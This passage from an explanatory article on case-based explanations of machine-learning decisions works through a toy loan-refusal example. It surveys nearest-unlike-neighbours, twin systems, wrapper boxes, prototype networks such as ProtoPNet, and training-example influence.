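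Q could also show that equally good models disagree. Suppose the lender subtracted one point for each missed payment instead of two. That rule would still approve A, B and E and refuse C, D and F, so it fits the past borrowers just as well, but Q would score +1 and get the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues show how to measure this disagreement. If 30% of a lender's equally good models would approve an applicant, a model picked at random from among them has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about that person, whichever verdict is right.

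Shapley values don't show which of the two rules is better. With A to F as the baseline, missed payments take 0.67 off Q's score under the lender's rule and 0.33 under the alternative, and both figures are accurate. An auditor can learn from the first figure that the lender's model used Q's missed payments and how much they lowered the score. Neither the figure nor the formula shows whether two points is a fair penalty, or which of the six records led the training procedure to set it at two.

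## Explaining a decision by retrieving similar cases

Retrieval methods use the records of the six people whose loans shaped the lender's rule, which surrogates and attributions leave out. They search these records for borrowers similar to Q and show what those people did. The idea comes from case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that took shape in the 1980s and 1990s. *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning* (Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a cycle of four phases. A system retrieves similar old cases, reuses their solutions, revises the result if it doesn't work, and retains the new case. Explaining why Q was refused mainly requires the retrieval phase, because the lender's model has already made the decision.

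### From six records to one sentence

The lender first decides how to represent a case. Here, it describes each borrower with two numbers, income and missed payments. Other systems store cases as graphs or text, and image systems often use embeddings.

Next comes the distance, a formula that turns a pair of cases into a single number. A simple one adds up the differences:

distance = difference in income (in tens of thousands) + w × difference in missed payments

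The weight w sets how much a missed payment counts. A program then calculates the distance from Q to every past borrower and ranks the borrowers by distance.

| Past borrower | Outcome | Distance from Q, w = 1 | Distance from Q, w = 2 | Distance from Q, scaled by range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | repaid | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| B | repaid | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.54 |
| C | defaulted | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| D | defaulted | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
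| E | repaid | 4.0 | 5.0 | 1.17 |
| F | defaulted | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.72 |

With w = 1, the three nearest borrowers are A, B and C, so the lender would have to write:

*Of the three past borrowers most similar to you, two repaid.*

That contradicts the refusal. With w = 2, which is the ratio in the lender's own rule, the nearest are C, D and A:

*Of the three past borrowers most similar to you, two defaulted.*

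Both sentences are true.

The last column shows a common way to put inputs on the same scale. *KLEOR* (Cummins and Bridge, 2006), a paper on choosing persuasive comparison cases, divides each difference by the range of that input. In the six records, incomes span 45,000 and missed payments span two. Scaling by those ranges also puts C, D and A first, but only by luck. If the lender added a record of somebody who missed ten payments, the range of missed payments would grow from two to nine, and each missed payment would count for less. A, B and C would then come first again, although neither Q nor the lending rule had changed.

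Someone also has to decide which of the ranked cases to show. Dodge lists three options: show everyone within a fixed distance, show the nearest few whatever their outcome, or show the nearest few with a particular outcome. A lender that searched only for defaulters would always find support for a refusal, as long as its records included some defaulters. It would show Q cases C, D and F, but not A.

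Finally, the lender presents the chosen cases with their outcomes. A bare list can puzzle people, because they may lack the knowledge to see why the cases are relevant. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) describes a system that also fits a small statistical model around the new case, to give readers some idea of how the differences between the new case and a retrieved one affect the outcome.

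### Similar cases, unlike neighbours and semi-factuals

C supports the refusal because C resembles Q and defaulted. The nearest unlike neighbour is the most similar past case with the opposite outcome. For Q, this is A under all three distances. A earned the same as Q, missed one fewer payment and repaid.

When a model misclassifies some of its own training cases, "opposite" can refer to either what the borrower did or what the model predicted for that borrower. Poché and colleagues define it by the model's prediction, which suits an auditor studying the model. The two definitions agree for the six past borrowers.

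Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, argue that a similar case with a different outcome (an "unlike neighbour") is usually more informative than one with the same outcome. Their example is an app that estimates whether someone is over the alcohol limit for driving. If a man had six units in an hour on an empty stomach, the app could tell him that a similar drinker was also over the limit. Or it could show him a man of the same weight who drank the same amount on an empty stomach over an hour and a half and was under the limit. He can learn from the second comparison that time matters and that waiting might help.

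Pairs as close as A and Q are rare. Keane and Smyth count an unlike neighbour as good if it differs from the query in at most two features, since people struggle to learn from pairs that differ in many ways. They compared cases on opposite sides of the boundary in 20 standard data sets, and in 19 of them fewer than 1% of the pairs were good. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, almost every pair differed in more than four. The count is somewhat strict, because it treats incomes of 30,000 and 30,001 as different, but allowing a tolerance of 1% didn't add many good pairs. The share of queries with a good match may also be higher than the share of good pairs, since each query needs only one. A is a close match for Q largely because the lender records only two facts about each person. Keane and Smyth propose inventing new cases modelled on the existing good pairs, but an invented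 borrower has no repayment history for an auditor to examine.

A semi-factual is a case that differs a good deal from the query and still got the same result. People express the thought with "even if". Pradeep and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose credit history is so good that the lender would have approved the loan even if their income had been somewhat lower. Poché and colleagues define the semi-factual as the farthest case with the same verdict:

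semi-factual(Q) = the case x that maximises distance(Q, x), among cases with the same verdict as Q

For Q this formula picks F, who earned less than Q and missed more payments. It doesn't help Q to learn that the lender would refuse even F, since F was a worse risk. A useful semi-factual has to differ from the applicant in the applicant's favour, and none of the three past defaulters does. The lender could invent one and accurately say that it would have refused Q even with an income of 39,000, but this makes the refusal sound firmer than it was, because an income of 40,000 would have reversed it.

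### Choosing cases near the boundary

Suppose another applicant earns 50,000 and has missed one payment. The lender's rule gives a score of +3, so the lender approves the loan. With w = 2, the nearest past borrower is E, who earned 60,000, also missed one payment, and repaid. E's repayment is weak support for the approval because E had a higher income and was therefore less risky than the applicant. A's repayment is better support because A earned only 30,000 with the same number of missed payments, and if A could repay, this applicant probably can.

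Explanation-oriented retrieval searches for cases that lie between the query and the decision boundary. In the first version of the method, an expert had to draw a curve for each input and each verdict, showing how useful a given difference would be in an explanation. In a small test, a domain expert preferred the case nearer the boundary over the nearest neighbour in eight of nine comparisons, and in the ninth the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

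Cummins and Bridge designed KLEOR to find such cases without the curves. It first finds the nearest miss, another name for the nearest unlike neighbour. The simplest variant, Sim-Miss, then takes the cases with the same outcome as the query and shows the one closest to the nearest miss. For the applicant with 50,000, the nearest miss is C, so KLEOR shows A, the repaid case closest to C.

This can go wrong when cases of one kind form separate clusters, because the chosen case may lie beyond the nearest miss. A second variant, Global-Sim, requires the chosen case to be closer to the query than the nearest miss is. A third, Attr-Sim, applies that check to each input separately and prefers the case that passes the most checks. All three KLEOR variants ignore a miss on the query's own side of the boundary, such as a stray record.

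Cummins and Bridge tested the variants on data about 127 drinkers in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005, including their breathalyser readings. Thirty staff and students from their department each made six comparisons, choosing which of two cases better convinced them of a correct prediction. They chose Sim-Miss cases 61 times out of 90, Attr-Sim cases 57 times, Global-Sim cases 36 times, and cases from the older method with expert curves 14 times. The comparisons left out queries for which a variant found no suitable case and used the nearest neighbour instead, which happened for 20% of queries with Sim-Miss and 41% with Global-Sim.

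For Q, all three variants would choose C, even though C earned about half as much as Q and lies farther from the boundary, with a score of −2.4 against Q's −1. The checks compare distances and do not test whether a case is a better risk than the query. No refused borrower in the records was a better risk than Q, so the persuasive precedent that KLEOR looks for does not exist. An auditor can learn from this that, by its own scoring, the lender has no record of anyone as creditworthy as Q who defaulted.

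Cummins and Bridge say they aim to justify a prediction, that is, to convince the user that it is right. They explain predictions from a system that itself compares cases. A lender could use KLEOR with any model, but the case KLEOR chose would then reveal little about how the model works.

### Coupled retrieval

Coupled retrieval searches for comparison cases using the same notion of similarity that drives the model's decision. The best-known form is the twin system, which *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) defines as a neural network and a case-retrieval program that run separately on the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the retrieval program uses the network's learned feature weights to find explanatory cases. If a network that prices houses relies heavily on location, for example, its twin should look for houses in the same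 area before houses with the same floor space. *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019), based on a survey of 1,102 papers, traces the idea, though not the name, back to the 1990s.

A complex network has no single list of weights, since an input can matter a great deal for one case and hardly at all for another. Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, therefore compare contributions. In a linear model, the contribution of input i is

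cᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ

which is its weight times its value. For Q the contributions are +3 for income and −4 for missed payments. For C they are +1.6 and −4, and for A they are +3 and −2. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 1.4 from Q to C and 2.0 from Q to A, exactly as in the column with w = 2. For neural networks, Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with attribution methods. They call the technique COLE.

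With coupling, changing the model changes the neighbours. The alternative rule subtracts one point per missed payment and approves Q. Missed payments contribute half as much under this rule, so w = 1 and Q's three nearest neighbours are A, B and C, two of whom repaid. Each list suits the rule it came from, whereas scaling by range gives C, D and A whichever rule the lender uses.

Kenny and Keane tested their method by having the twin predict from the nearest training cases and measuring how often its predictions matched the network's. On seven tabular data sets, a twin without weights agreed with the network 91.1% of the time on average. Agreement rose to about 95% with one set of weights for the whole data set, and to 99.0% with contributions from an attribution method called DeepLIFT. The improvement was smaller on credit card default data, from 97.1% to 99.0%. For images, mean agreement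 was 84.9% with activations, the raw values in one of the network's later layers, and 99.6% with contributions.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance. Kenny and Keane removed the training cases that the network had misclassified before testing. When they left those cases in, agreement fell, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same. The contributions also depend on which class the network predicts. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) describes the effect as finding neighbours that the network assigns to the same class as the query. This probably accounts for part of the agreement.

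Even perfect weights can't make up for sparse records. Q's lender could predict the verdict for each of the 24 invented applicants from the test of the missed-payments surrogate by a vote of the three nearest past borrowers. With w = 2, the vote matches the lending rule on 19 of the 24 and gives the same 24 verdicts as the surrogate. With w = 1, it also matches the rule on 19, but errs on different applicants, including Q. Coupling corrects the explanation for Q, but six borrowers are too few to show where the boundary runs.

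Retrieved cases can still show why a model made a particular mistake. In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network reads a handwritten 6 as a 0. The three nearest training images are all labelled 0 but look like sixes, so someone checking the data would know which images to inspect. For a correctly recognised 4, their system highlighted the gap at the top of the digit, and the nearest unlike neighbour was a 9, in which a stroke closes that gap. *Advancing Post-hoc Case-based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) takes up this idea, marking the matching parts of the two images so that viewers can see what the comparison is based on.

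Kenny and Keane themselves consider twin systems much closer to justifying a network's answer than to describing its reasoning. The network computes its answer from its parameters, and the twin retrieves similar cases afterwards.

### Testing whether a similarity measure reflects the model

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposes three minimum requirements for a similarity measure and tests 14 measures on six data sets of images, text and tables.

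The randomisation test checks whether the measure depends on the model. It ranks the training cases by similarity to a query, first using the trained model and then an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings are nearly the same, the measure does not reflect what the model learned. The identical class test checks whether the most similar training case belongs to the class that the model predicted. It rules out explanations such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog".

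The identical subclass test is finer-grained. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained models to tell those two apart, and checked whether the case most similar to the query came from the same original class. If a model has learned only "animal" and "vehicle", a picture of a frog is a poor explanation of why it classified a cat as an animal.

| Similarity measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
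|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Straight-line distance, all hidden layers | failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

The numbers are average success rates. Raw distance fails the randomisation test by definition because it doesn't use the model. Distance in the last hidden layer passes the test and finds cases of the right class far more often than raw distance, but it does no better on subclasses.

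Gradient cosine did best. The gradient for a case lists how the model's error on that case would change if each parameter changed slightly. Gradient cosine counts two cases as similar if their gradients point in the same direction, even if one gradient is much larger. The influence function, which estimates how much removing a training case would change the model's error, did badly because a few training cases with very large gradients ranked highest for many queries. This doesn't show that it measures influence poorly, because the most influential training case often isn't similar to the query.

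The near-perfect score for gradient cosine on the class test owes something to how the measure works. Hanawa and colleagues show that for a simple linear classifier it is the product of two terms:

gradient cosine = (similarity of the errors) × (similarity of the inputs)

An error here is the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the case's label. For the query, the predicted class is used as the label. The first term can be negative only when the two cases have different labels, so the measure favours cases whose label matches the prediction.

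Hanawa and colleagues want this because they worry that people will dismiss a sound model if its explanations look illogical. An auditor may want the opposite. With w = 1, Q's nearest neighbour is A, who repaid, so that distance fails the identical class test. But the auditor should know if a borrower very similar to a refused applicant repaid. The randomisation test is the most useful of the three for an audit, though passing it shows only that the model makes some difference to the ranking.

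### Newer retrieval systems

Pradeep and colleagues reviewed 101 papers and sorted case-based explanation systems into three types. In a pure system, the same case comparison produces both the prediction and the explanation. In a twin system, a separate model makes the prediction. Hybrid systems combine case retrieval with general-purpose explanation tools such as SHAP, and one uses this combination to explain a neural network's diagnoses of lung cancer. The review found relatively little work on hybrids, and it found that most systems of any type offer fixed explanations that users cannot question.

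Many newer techniques handle cases that do not fit in a row of numbers. An edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one text or diagram into another. Some systems use an ontology, a formal map of the concepts in a field, to match drugs of the same class that have different names. Others learn the distance from data, but then the distance itself may need explaining. For large collections, a two-stage search called MAC/FAC discards clearly irrelevant cases with a fast filter and compares only the rest in detail.

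Pradeep and colleagues also suggest comparing cases only on the features that SHAP ranks as most influential. Their example is an imagined hospital system that predicts adverse drug reactions and matches patients on kidney function and drug interactions. This would shorten the explanation, but the choice of cases would then depend on the baseline used for SHAP. If the baseline is all six past borrowers, missed payments matter most for Q's score, and the borrowers closest to Q on missed payments are C and D, who both defaulted. If the baseline is the three defaulters, income matters most, and the closest borrowers on income are A and B, who both repaid.

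COLE avoids this problem for the lender's rule because a new baseline shifts every borrower's contribution by the same amount, leaving the differences between borrowers unchanged. This may not hold for a neural network. Poché and colleagues point out that researchers also doubt whether attribution methods capture how such networks work.

### Dodge's objections and Leake's replies

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier predicts by a vote of the k most similar training cases. Dodge thinks it is a bad idea to explain a model with similar cases unless the model is such a classifier or something like it. Few models are, and in a 2021 survey of Kaggle, a machine learning community, at most 3.3% of respondents could have been using one. In a reply to Dodge, *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) accepts several of the criticisms but thinks they apply only to some forms of the method.

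Dodge first objects that people seem to dislike these explanations, and he cites several user studies. Leake answers that those studies mostly asked people to judge fairness, often in areas where comparing cases works badly. One study explained a car insurance decision by describing a similar driver who later had an accident. Accidents are largely a matter of chance, so two similar drivers can have different records, and people were right to be sceptical. Leake expects similar cases to be more convincing in house valuation, where similar houses do sell for similar prices. Loans probably fall in between.

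Dodge also objects that distance is a poor guide to how much a difference matters. An extra 10,000 in income would move Q and F the same distance, but it would get Q's loan approved and change nothing for F, who is far from the boundary. Missing information makes the problem worse. Q might have savings, as A did, while C and D had none, but a lender that doesn't record savings would still present C and D as Q's closest matches. Leake agrees that these are real difficulties, but says that researchers have found good ways to represent cases in many fields and that a system can also explain its similarity measure. That helps with the varying meaning of distance, but not with unrecorded savings.

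The third objection is that examples cannot prove a general rule and sometimes contradict the decision they are supposed to explain. In an earlier study with a model trained on real data, Dodge and colleagues generated explanations of the form "the training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended". For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of the identical people in the training set had the outcome that the model predicted. Leake concedes that cases are not proof but thinks they can offer reassurance about an answer if the old cases are accurate and similar problems in that field tend to have similar solutions. Someone who knows the field can also use them to check the answer. An explanation that contradicts the decision may embarrass the system's owner, but it gives an auditor good reason to examine the decision more closely.

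Dodge's last objection is that the method needs access to the training data and permission to show it, which can conflict with privacy. Leake replies that other kinds of explanation have drawbacks too, such as revealing what a company's model has learned.

The most useful part of Leake's reply is a table of four variants. They differ in whether the search is coupled to the model and whether the system explains why the cases are relevant. For Q, they might look like this:

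| Variant | Search coupled to the model | Relevance explained | What Q receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | no | no | C, D and A, with their outcomes |
| Coupled | yes | no | C, D and A, with their outcomes |
| Relevance explained | no | yes | the same, with a note that the search scaled each input by its range |
| Coupled and explained | yes | yes | the same, with a note that one missed payment counts as much as 20,000 of income, as in the lending rule |

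Leake concludes that any of the four variants can help establish trust in an answer, but only the two coupled ones can establish trust in the system that produced it. Q can't tell the basic variant from the coupled one, because both lead to the same three people. An auditor with access to the search program could tell them apart by rerunning it with a different model and checking whether the neighbours change.

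Leake is right that uncoupled cases are no evidence of how a system works, but coupling can be a disadvantage for judging a single answer. If two points is too harsh a penalty for a missed payment, a coupled search repeats the error by ranking C and D, who missed as many payments as Q, ahead of A and B, who earned about as much as Q. A search with independently chosen weights is a better check on whether Q would repay.

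Coupling also does not answer Dodge's central complaint, because the lender's rule did not look up C or D when it refused Q. The lender could truthfully say that it refused Q because of C and D only if its model looked up past cases to make its decisions.

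## Models that decide by comparing cases

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a program that finds the three past borrowers most similar to each new applicant and approves the loan if at least two of them repaid. This is a k-nearest-neighbours classifier with k = 3. It resolves Dodge's complaint, because the cases the lender shows Q would be the ones that decided Q's application.

### When the neighbours make the decision

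The lender keeps w = 2 in the distance formula, so C and D, who defaulted, outvote A, who repaid, and the program refuses Q. Nothing else affects the decision, so an auditor who has the six records, the distance formula and the value of k can redo the calculation by hand.

This vote sometimes predicted the old lending rule's decisions wrongly. For example, the rule approves the applicant with an income of 50,000 and two missed payments, but two of the three nearest past borrowers (E, C and D) defaulted, so the vote predicts a refusal. If the lender decides by the vote instead, it refuses the loan because of E, C and D. Citing those three borrowers is then an exact explanation, but only because the lender replaced the rule with the vote and so changed the decision.

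Hazard, Fusting and colleagues (2019), in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, praise nearest-neighbour models because an auditor can usually trace an output to the exact data behind it. They worked for Diveplane, which was marketing this kind of technology, but they acknowledge the problems that made it fall out of favour. Searching a large data set is slow. Irrelevant inputs, or inputs with large numerical ranges, can dominate the distance, and when there are many inputs it becomes hard to tell near cases from far ones. The result can also depend on k. With w = 1, the model would approve Q based on the three nearest borrowers but refuse Q based on the five nearest.

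One way they address the problem of scale is to multiply the differences instead of adding them, so that measuring income in different units never changes the ranking. But a single difference of zero makes the whole product zero, so Q would be at distance zero from A, who earned the same, and from C and D, who missed the same number of payments. Hazard and colleagues therefore replace each difference with an expected difference that allows for measurement error and is never zero.

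### Using a neural network's embeddings

For photographs and text, researchers have combined nearest-neighbour models with neural networks. The network computes the embeddings, and the simpler nearest-neighbour model compares them to decide.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, looked for neighbours at every layer of a trained network, 75 per layer. For each possible label j, their classifier counts the neighbours that disagree:

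α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j

It then compares this count with the counts for several hundred held-out cases whose labels are known. The share of held-out cases with a count at least as high measures how well the training data support label j. The classifier picks the label with the highest share and reports that share as the prediction's credibility. On handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. On images unlike the training data, credibility fell below 10%, while the network's confidence stayed between 20% and 50%. But with a four-layer network, the classifier would use 300 neighbours for each decision, counting repeats, which is too many to show anyone.

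In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a language model on labelled texts in the usual way. They then run the training texts through it again, save the values from one layer, just before the output, and average them over the words to get an embedding for each text. They fit a simple model, the wrapper box, to these embeddings and their labels. For a new text, the language model supplies only the embedding, and the wrapper box makes the decision.

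They tried three kinds of wrapper. The first labels a new text by a vote among the labels of the five nearest training texts. The second is a decision tree, which sorts the training texts into groups and gives a new text the majority label of the group it falls into. The third divides the training texts into as many clusters as there are labels and gives a new text the majority label of the nearest cluster.

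The tests used two data sets. ToxiGen contains 9,900 statements generated by GPT-3 that people rated for toxicity. The e-SNLI data set contains about 569,000 pairs of sentences, and the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Three language models (BART-large, DeBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large), three wrappers and four measures of performance gave 36 comparisons between a wrapper and the original model per data set. According to the paper's tables, the difference was significant in 7 comparisons on ToxiGen and 13 on e-SNLI. The paper's text instead gives 6 and 13 out of 48.

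All 13 differences on e-SNLI were losses of at most 2.8 percentage points. On ToxiGen, the wrappers gained precision (the share of flagged statements that really were toxic) in three comparisons and lost recall (the share of toxic statements that they flagged) in four. With DeBERTa, the tree's accuracy was almost the same as the original model's, but recall fell from 74% to 62%. Anyone auditing a content filter would want to know about this drop, which an accuracy figure would not show.

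Su and colleagues also tested four larger language models that had no training on the tasks, and the wrappers did much better than the models alone. Adding the wrapper to Llama 2, for example, raised accuracy on ToxiGen from 61% to 82%. The comparison favours the wrapper, because it had learned from thousands of labelled statements while Llama 2 had only an instruction.

Su and colleagues stress that the explanations are faithful to the wrapper, not to the original network. The two can give different answers for the same case. If a firm lets the network decide and runs the wrapper only to produce explanations, the neighbours explain the wrapper's decision rather than the one the firm issued. An auditor therefore has to check which model made the issued decision. Even if the wrapper made it, the neighbours explain the vote but not the embedding that made them neighbours, and that embedding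 comes from a network as hard to interpret as before.

### Cases used and cases shown

An explanation is complete only if it shows every case the model used to decide. That is easy with five neighbours, but each group in Su and colleagues' trees holds at least 20 training texts, and the two clusters they got from DeBERTa's embeddings of ToxiGen hold 5,180 and 1,800. Those clusters are too large for anyone to read in full, and every statement assigned to the same cluster has the same explanation.

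A developer can show only some of the cases, which are then not the full basis of the decision, or build a model that uses fewer cases, which may be less accurate. For nearest neighbours, the loss of accuracy may be small. In early experiments, Su and colleagues got similar results with one to nine neighbours.

An explanation that lists only some of the cases behind a decision can make it look as if most of them supported the opposite decision. Suppose the lender uses w = 1 and k = 5. Q's nearest borrowers, in order, are A, B, C, D and F. Three of the five defaulted, so the program refuses Q. If the lender's letter lists only the nearest three, Q reads about A, B and C, two of whom repaid.

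One ToxiGen statement says that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. Human raters had labelled it harmful, but the nearest-neighbour wrapper classified it as benign. The closest training statement makes almost the same point about society instead of government, and it is labelled harmful. At least three of the five neighbours must have been labelled benign, but someone who saw only the closest would conclude that the neighbours supported a harmful label.

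Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest few cases whose majority agrees with the decision. For Q, these would be A, C and D. The letter would no longer contradict the refusal, but only because the lender left out B, who is more similar to Q than C or D, so an auditor should ask for all five cases.

Example attribution expresses the vote as a sum. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a set of weights on the training examples such that the weighted labels add up to the prediction:

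prediction = Σ aᵢ · yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, for example 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, and aᵢ is its weight. With w = 2 and k = 3, C, D and A each have a weight of one third and the others have a weight of zero, so the prediction for Q is 0.33. Some classifiers give closer cases more weight. If each neighbour's weight is inversely proportional to its distance, the weights are 0.38 for C, 0.35 for D and 0.27 for A, and the prediction falls to 0.27.

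Different weights can give the same sum. Defaulters have a label of 0, so moving all of C's and D's weight to F would still give 0.33, even though F had no vote. SHAP has a similar weakness, since its contributions add up to the score whatever the baseline. The weights on C, D and A are informative because the classifier used them.

Dong and colleagues obtain their weights much as a wrapper box would, by running a nearest-neighbour classifier on a network's embeddings. They found that a few training examples could account for a prediction with no loss of accuracy compared with the original network. Accuracy could depend heavily on which layer supplied the embeddings, so an auditor should ask how the developer chose that layer.

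### Prototype networks

Knowing that a model found two photographs similar doesn't help much if you can't tell which parts it compared. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) designed ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of images, and trained it to identify 200 species of bird. Their co-author Rudin argues for readable models in high-stakes decisions.

ProtoPNet divides its internal representation of a photo into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own embedding, which stands for a patch of the photo. It also stores ten prototypes for each species. A prototype is the embedding of a patch from a training photo, such as the head of a particular woodpecker. The network measures the distance d from each prototype to each cell and converts it into a similarity score:

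similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

The tiny number ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. For each prototype, the network keeps only the score of the best-matching cell. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species, and predicts the species with the highest total. In one photo of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing, and both scores went into the total that decided the prediction.

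Training has three stages. The first adjusts the network so that patches cluster around prototypes of their own species and away from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photo of the same species, so that every prototype can be shown as a picture. The third adjusts the weights, pushing those that link a prototype to other species towards zero. This makes the network less likely to identify a woodpecker by ruling out sparrows.

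Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

ProtoPNet classifies an image using its scores for 2,000 prototypes, but its designers recommended showing only a small fixed number of the highest-scoring ones. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) proposes a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to state enough facts that any image fitting them would get the same classification. One way to meet this standard is to list prototypes from the highest score down. Each unlisted prototype can score anywhere from zero to the lowest listed score, so the list is long enough when no combination of scores in that range could change the classification.

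Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) measured the length of these lists in *Beyond L₂*. ProtoPNet's lists averaged 314 prototypes on the bird photos. PIP-Net, a later design in which most weights are zero and none are negative, averaged 18, with accuracy about one percentage point lower. Soria and colleagues did not remove redundant prototypes after training, which would have shortened the lists.

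By the same standard, the lender that uses five neighbours could explain Q's refusal by naming only C, D and F, because their three votes out of five guarantee it. That explanation would be sufficient, but it would omit A and B, the two borrowers most like Q.

### What the network treats as similar

ProtoPNet's explanation assumes that a patch with a high similarity score looks like the prototype to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that a patch can score high without looking like the prototype, and that a patch that does look like it can score low.

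In one experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues started with a photo in which the network had matched a bird's head to a prototype head, and added noise too faint for people to notice, designed to move the match elsewhere. The network then computed an even higher similarity between the prototype head and the bird's stomach. It still identified the species correctly, so checking its answers would not have exposed the problem. However, someone has to craft such noise deliberately, and the researchers give examples rather than a success rate.

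Their other experiment is more worrying for an auditor because it needs no attacker. They compressed the training photos of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the photos came from different sources. They then tested the trained network on photos of those species with and without compression. The two versions look almost identical to people, but similarity scores were much lower for the uncompressed photos. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, while its explanations highlighted parts of the bird. A hospital that collects scans from two kinds of machine could have the same problem, and doctors would find it much harder to spot than an explanation that matches a bird's head to a stomach. Training on altered images made the network more robust but less accurate.

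The highlighted regions are also doubtful. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) argue that ProtoPNet and its successors respond to the entire image even when the highlighted region covers only a beak. Their alternative limits how much of the image can affect each cell.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on such networks and concludes that the difference between what networks score as similar and what people see as similar remains unresolved. A high similarity score doesn't show whether the match was in colour, shape or texture. LucidPPN separates colour from the other two but leaves shape and texture combined.

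Recent papers address different parts of the problem. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, found that a class's prototypes often repeat the same feature. They form prototypes by clustering features from large pretrained vision models, and they score the results on how distinct the parts are and how much of the object they cover. *OPAL* (2026) tests whether a prototype stays on the same body part across photos of a species and after small changes to a photo. This test directly addresses the example of the head and the stomach, but it requires photos in which people have marked the parts, and only the bird photos among the study's five data sets have such marks.

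*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes that look more like the image in question. The paper describes human judgments as the ideal test but impractical, and instead uses two automatic measures of visual similarity, LPIPS and DISTS. Both compare images through the features of a neural network, so they are a weak check on whether a network's similarity scores match what a person would see. None of these repairs would necessarily catch the JPEG problem, since a prototype can stay on the beak and look like the beak while its score depends on compression.

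### Removing cases to change a decision

When past cases make the decision, a person can contest it by challenging the cases. Su and colleagues tested how many training examples one would have to remove to change a wrapper's answer. For nearest neighbours, their program removes the closest example that supports the answer, takes the vote again and repeats until the answer changes. These are the results with DeBERTa's embeddings:

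| Wrapper | ToxiGen: answers changed | ToxiGen: median removed | e-SNLI: answers changed | e-SNLI: median removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Decision tree | 12% | 24 | 3% | 89 |
| Clusters | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |

Two earlier algorithms, designed for a linear classifier, succeeded for about 27% of ToxiGen statements and fewer than 1% of e-SNLI pairs. Nearest neighbours had a perfect score, but removing enough of the examples that voted for a result will always change it, so the number removed is more informative. The cluster wrapper's result typically changed only after more than 90% of ToxiGen's 6,980 training statements were removed, so challenging individual statements would be pointless. The tree usually failed because the program removed examples only from the group that the text fell into.

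Q's refusal is fragile by this measure. With w = 2 and k = 3, removing C brings B into the vote, so two of the three neighbours have repaid and the program approves the loan. If Q can show that the lender recorded C's default by mistake, the refusal no longer holds. Removing D instead would have the same effect, so more than one record may count as responsible. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the sets they find may not be unique or the smallest possible.

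Their test also keeps the embeddings fixed, although the language model learned them from all the training texts, including those the program later removes from the vote. The lender has the same problem. It took w = 2 from its old formula, which it had fitted to all six borrowers, so C's record may still affect the distances after the lender deletes C from the vote. To measure C's full effect, the lender would have to refit the formula without C.

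## Measuring which training examples shaped a decision

The influence of a training example is how much the model's output would change if the developer removed that example or gave it a different weight. Influence differs from similarity even when the model decides by comparing cases. When the lender decides by a vote of the three nearest past borrowers, with missed payments counted double, removing either C or D turns Q's refusal into an approval. Removing A does not change the decision, although A is one of the three cases the lender would show Q. B takes A's place in the vote, but B also repaid, so the lender still refuses Q by two votes to one.

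Removing one case at a time can also miss influence that several cases share. If the lender had entered C's record twice, the three nearest cases would be D and both copies of C. Deleting any one of them would bring A into the vote, but the two remaining defaulters would still outvote A. Each of the three would therefore show no influence alone, even though together they decide the case.

### Refitting the lending formula

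Under the lender's original formula, a record affects Q only through the parameters. Suppose the lender fixed the value of income at one point per 10,000 and fitted only the penalty for a missed payment. It set a target score of 3.9 for borrowers who repaid and −3.9 for borrowers who defaulted. It then chose the penalty with the smallest average loss, where each borrower's loss is half the squared distance between their score and their target. With these targets, the best penalty is exactly 2. The lender can measure each borrower's influence by leaving that person out and fitting the penalty again.

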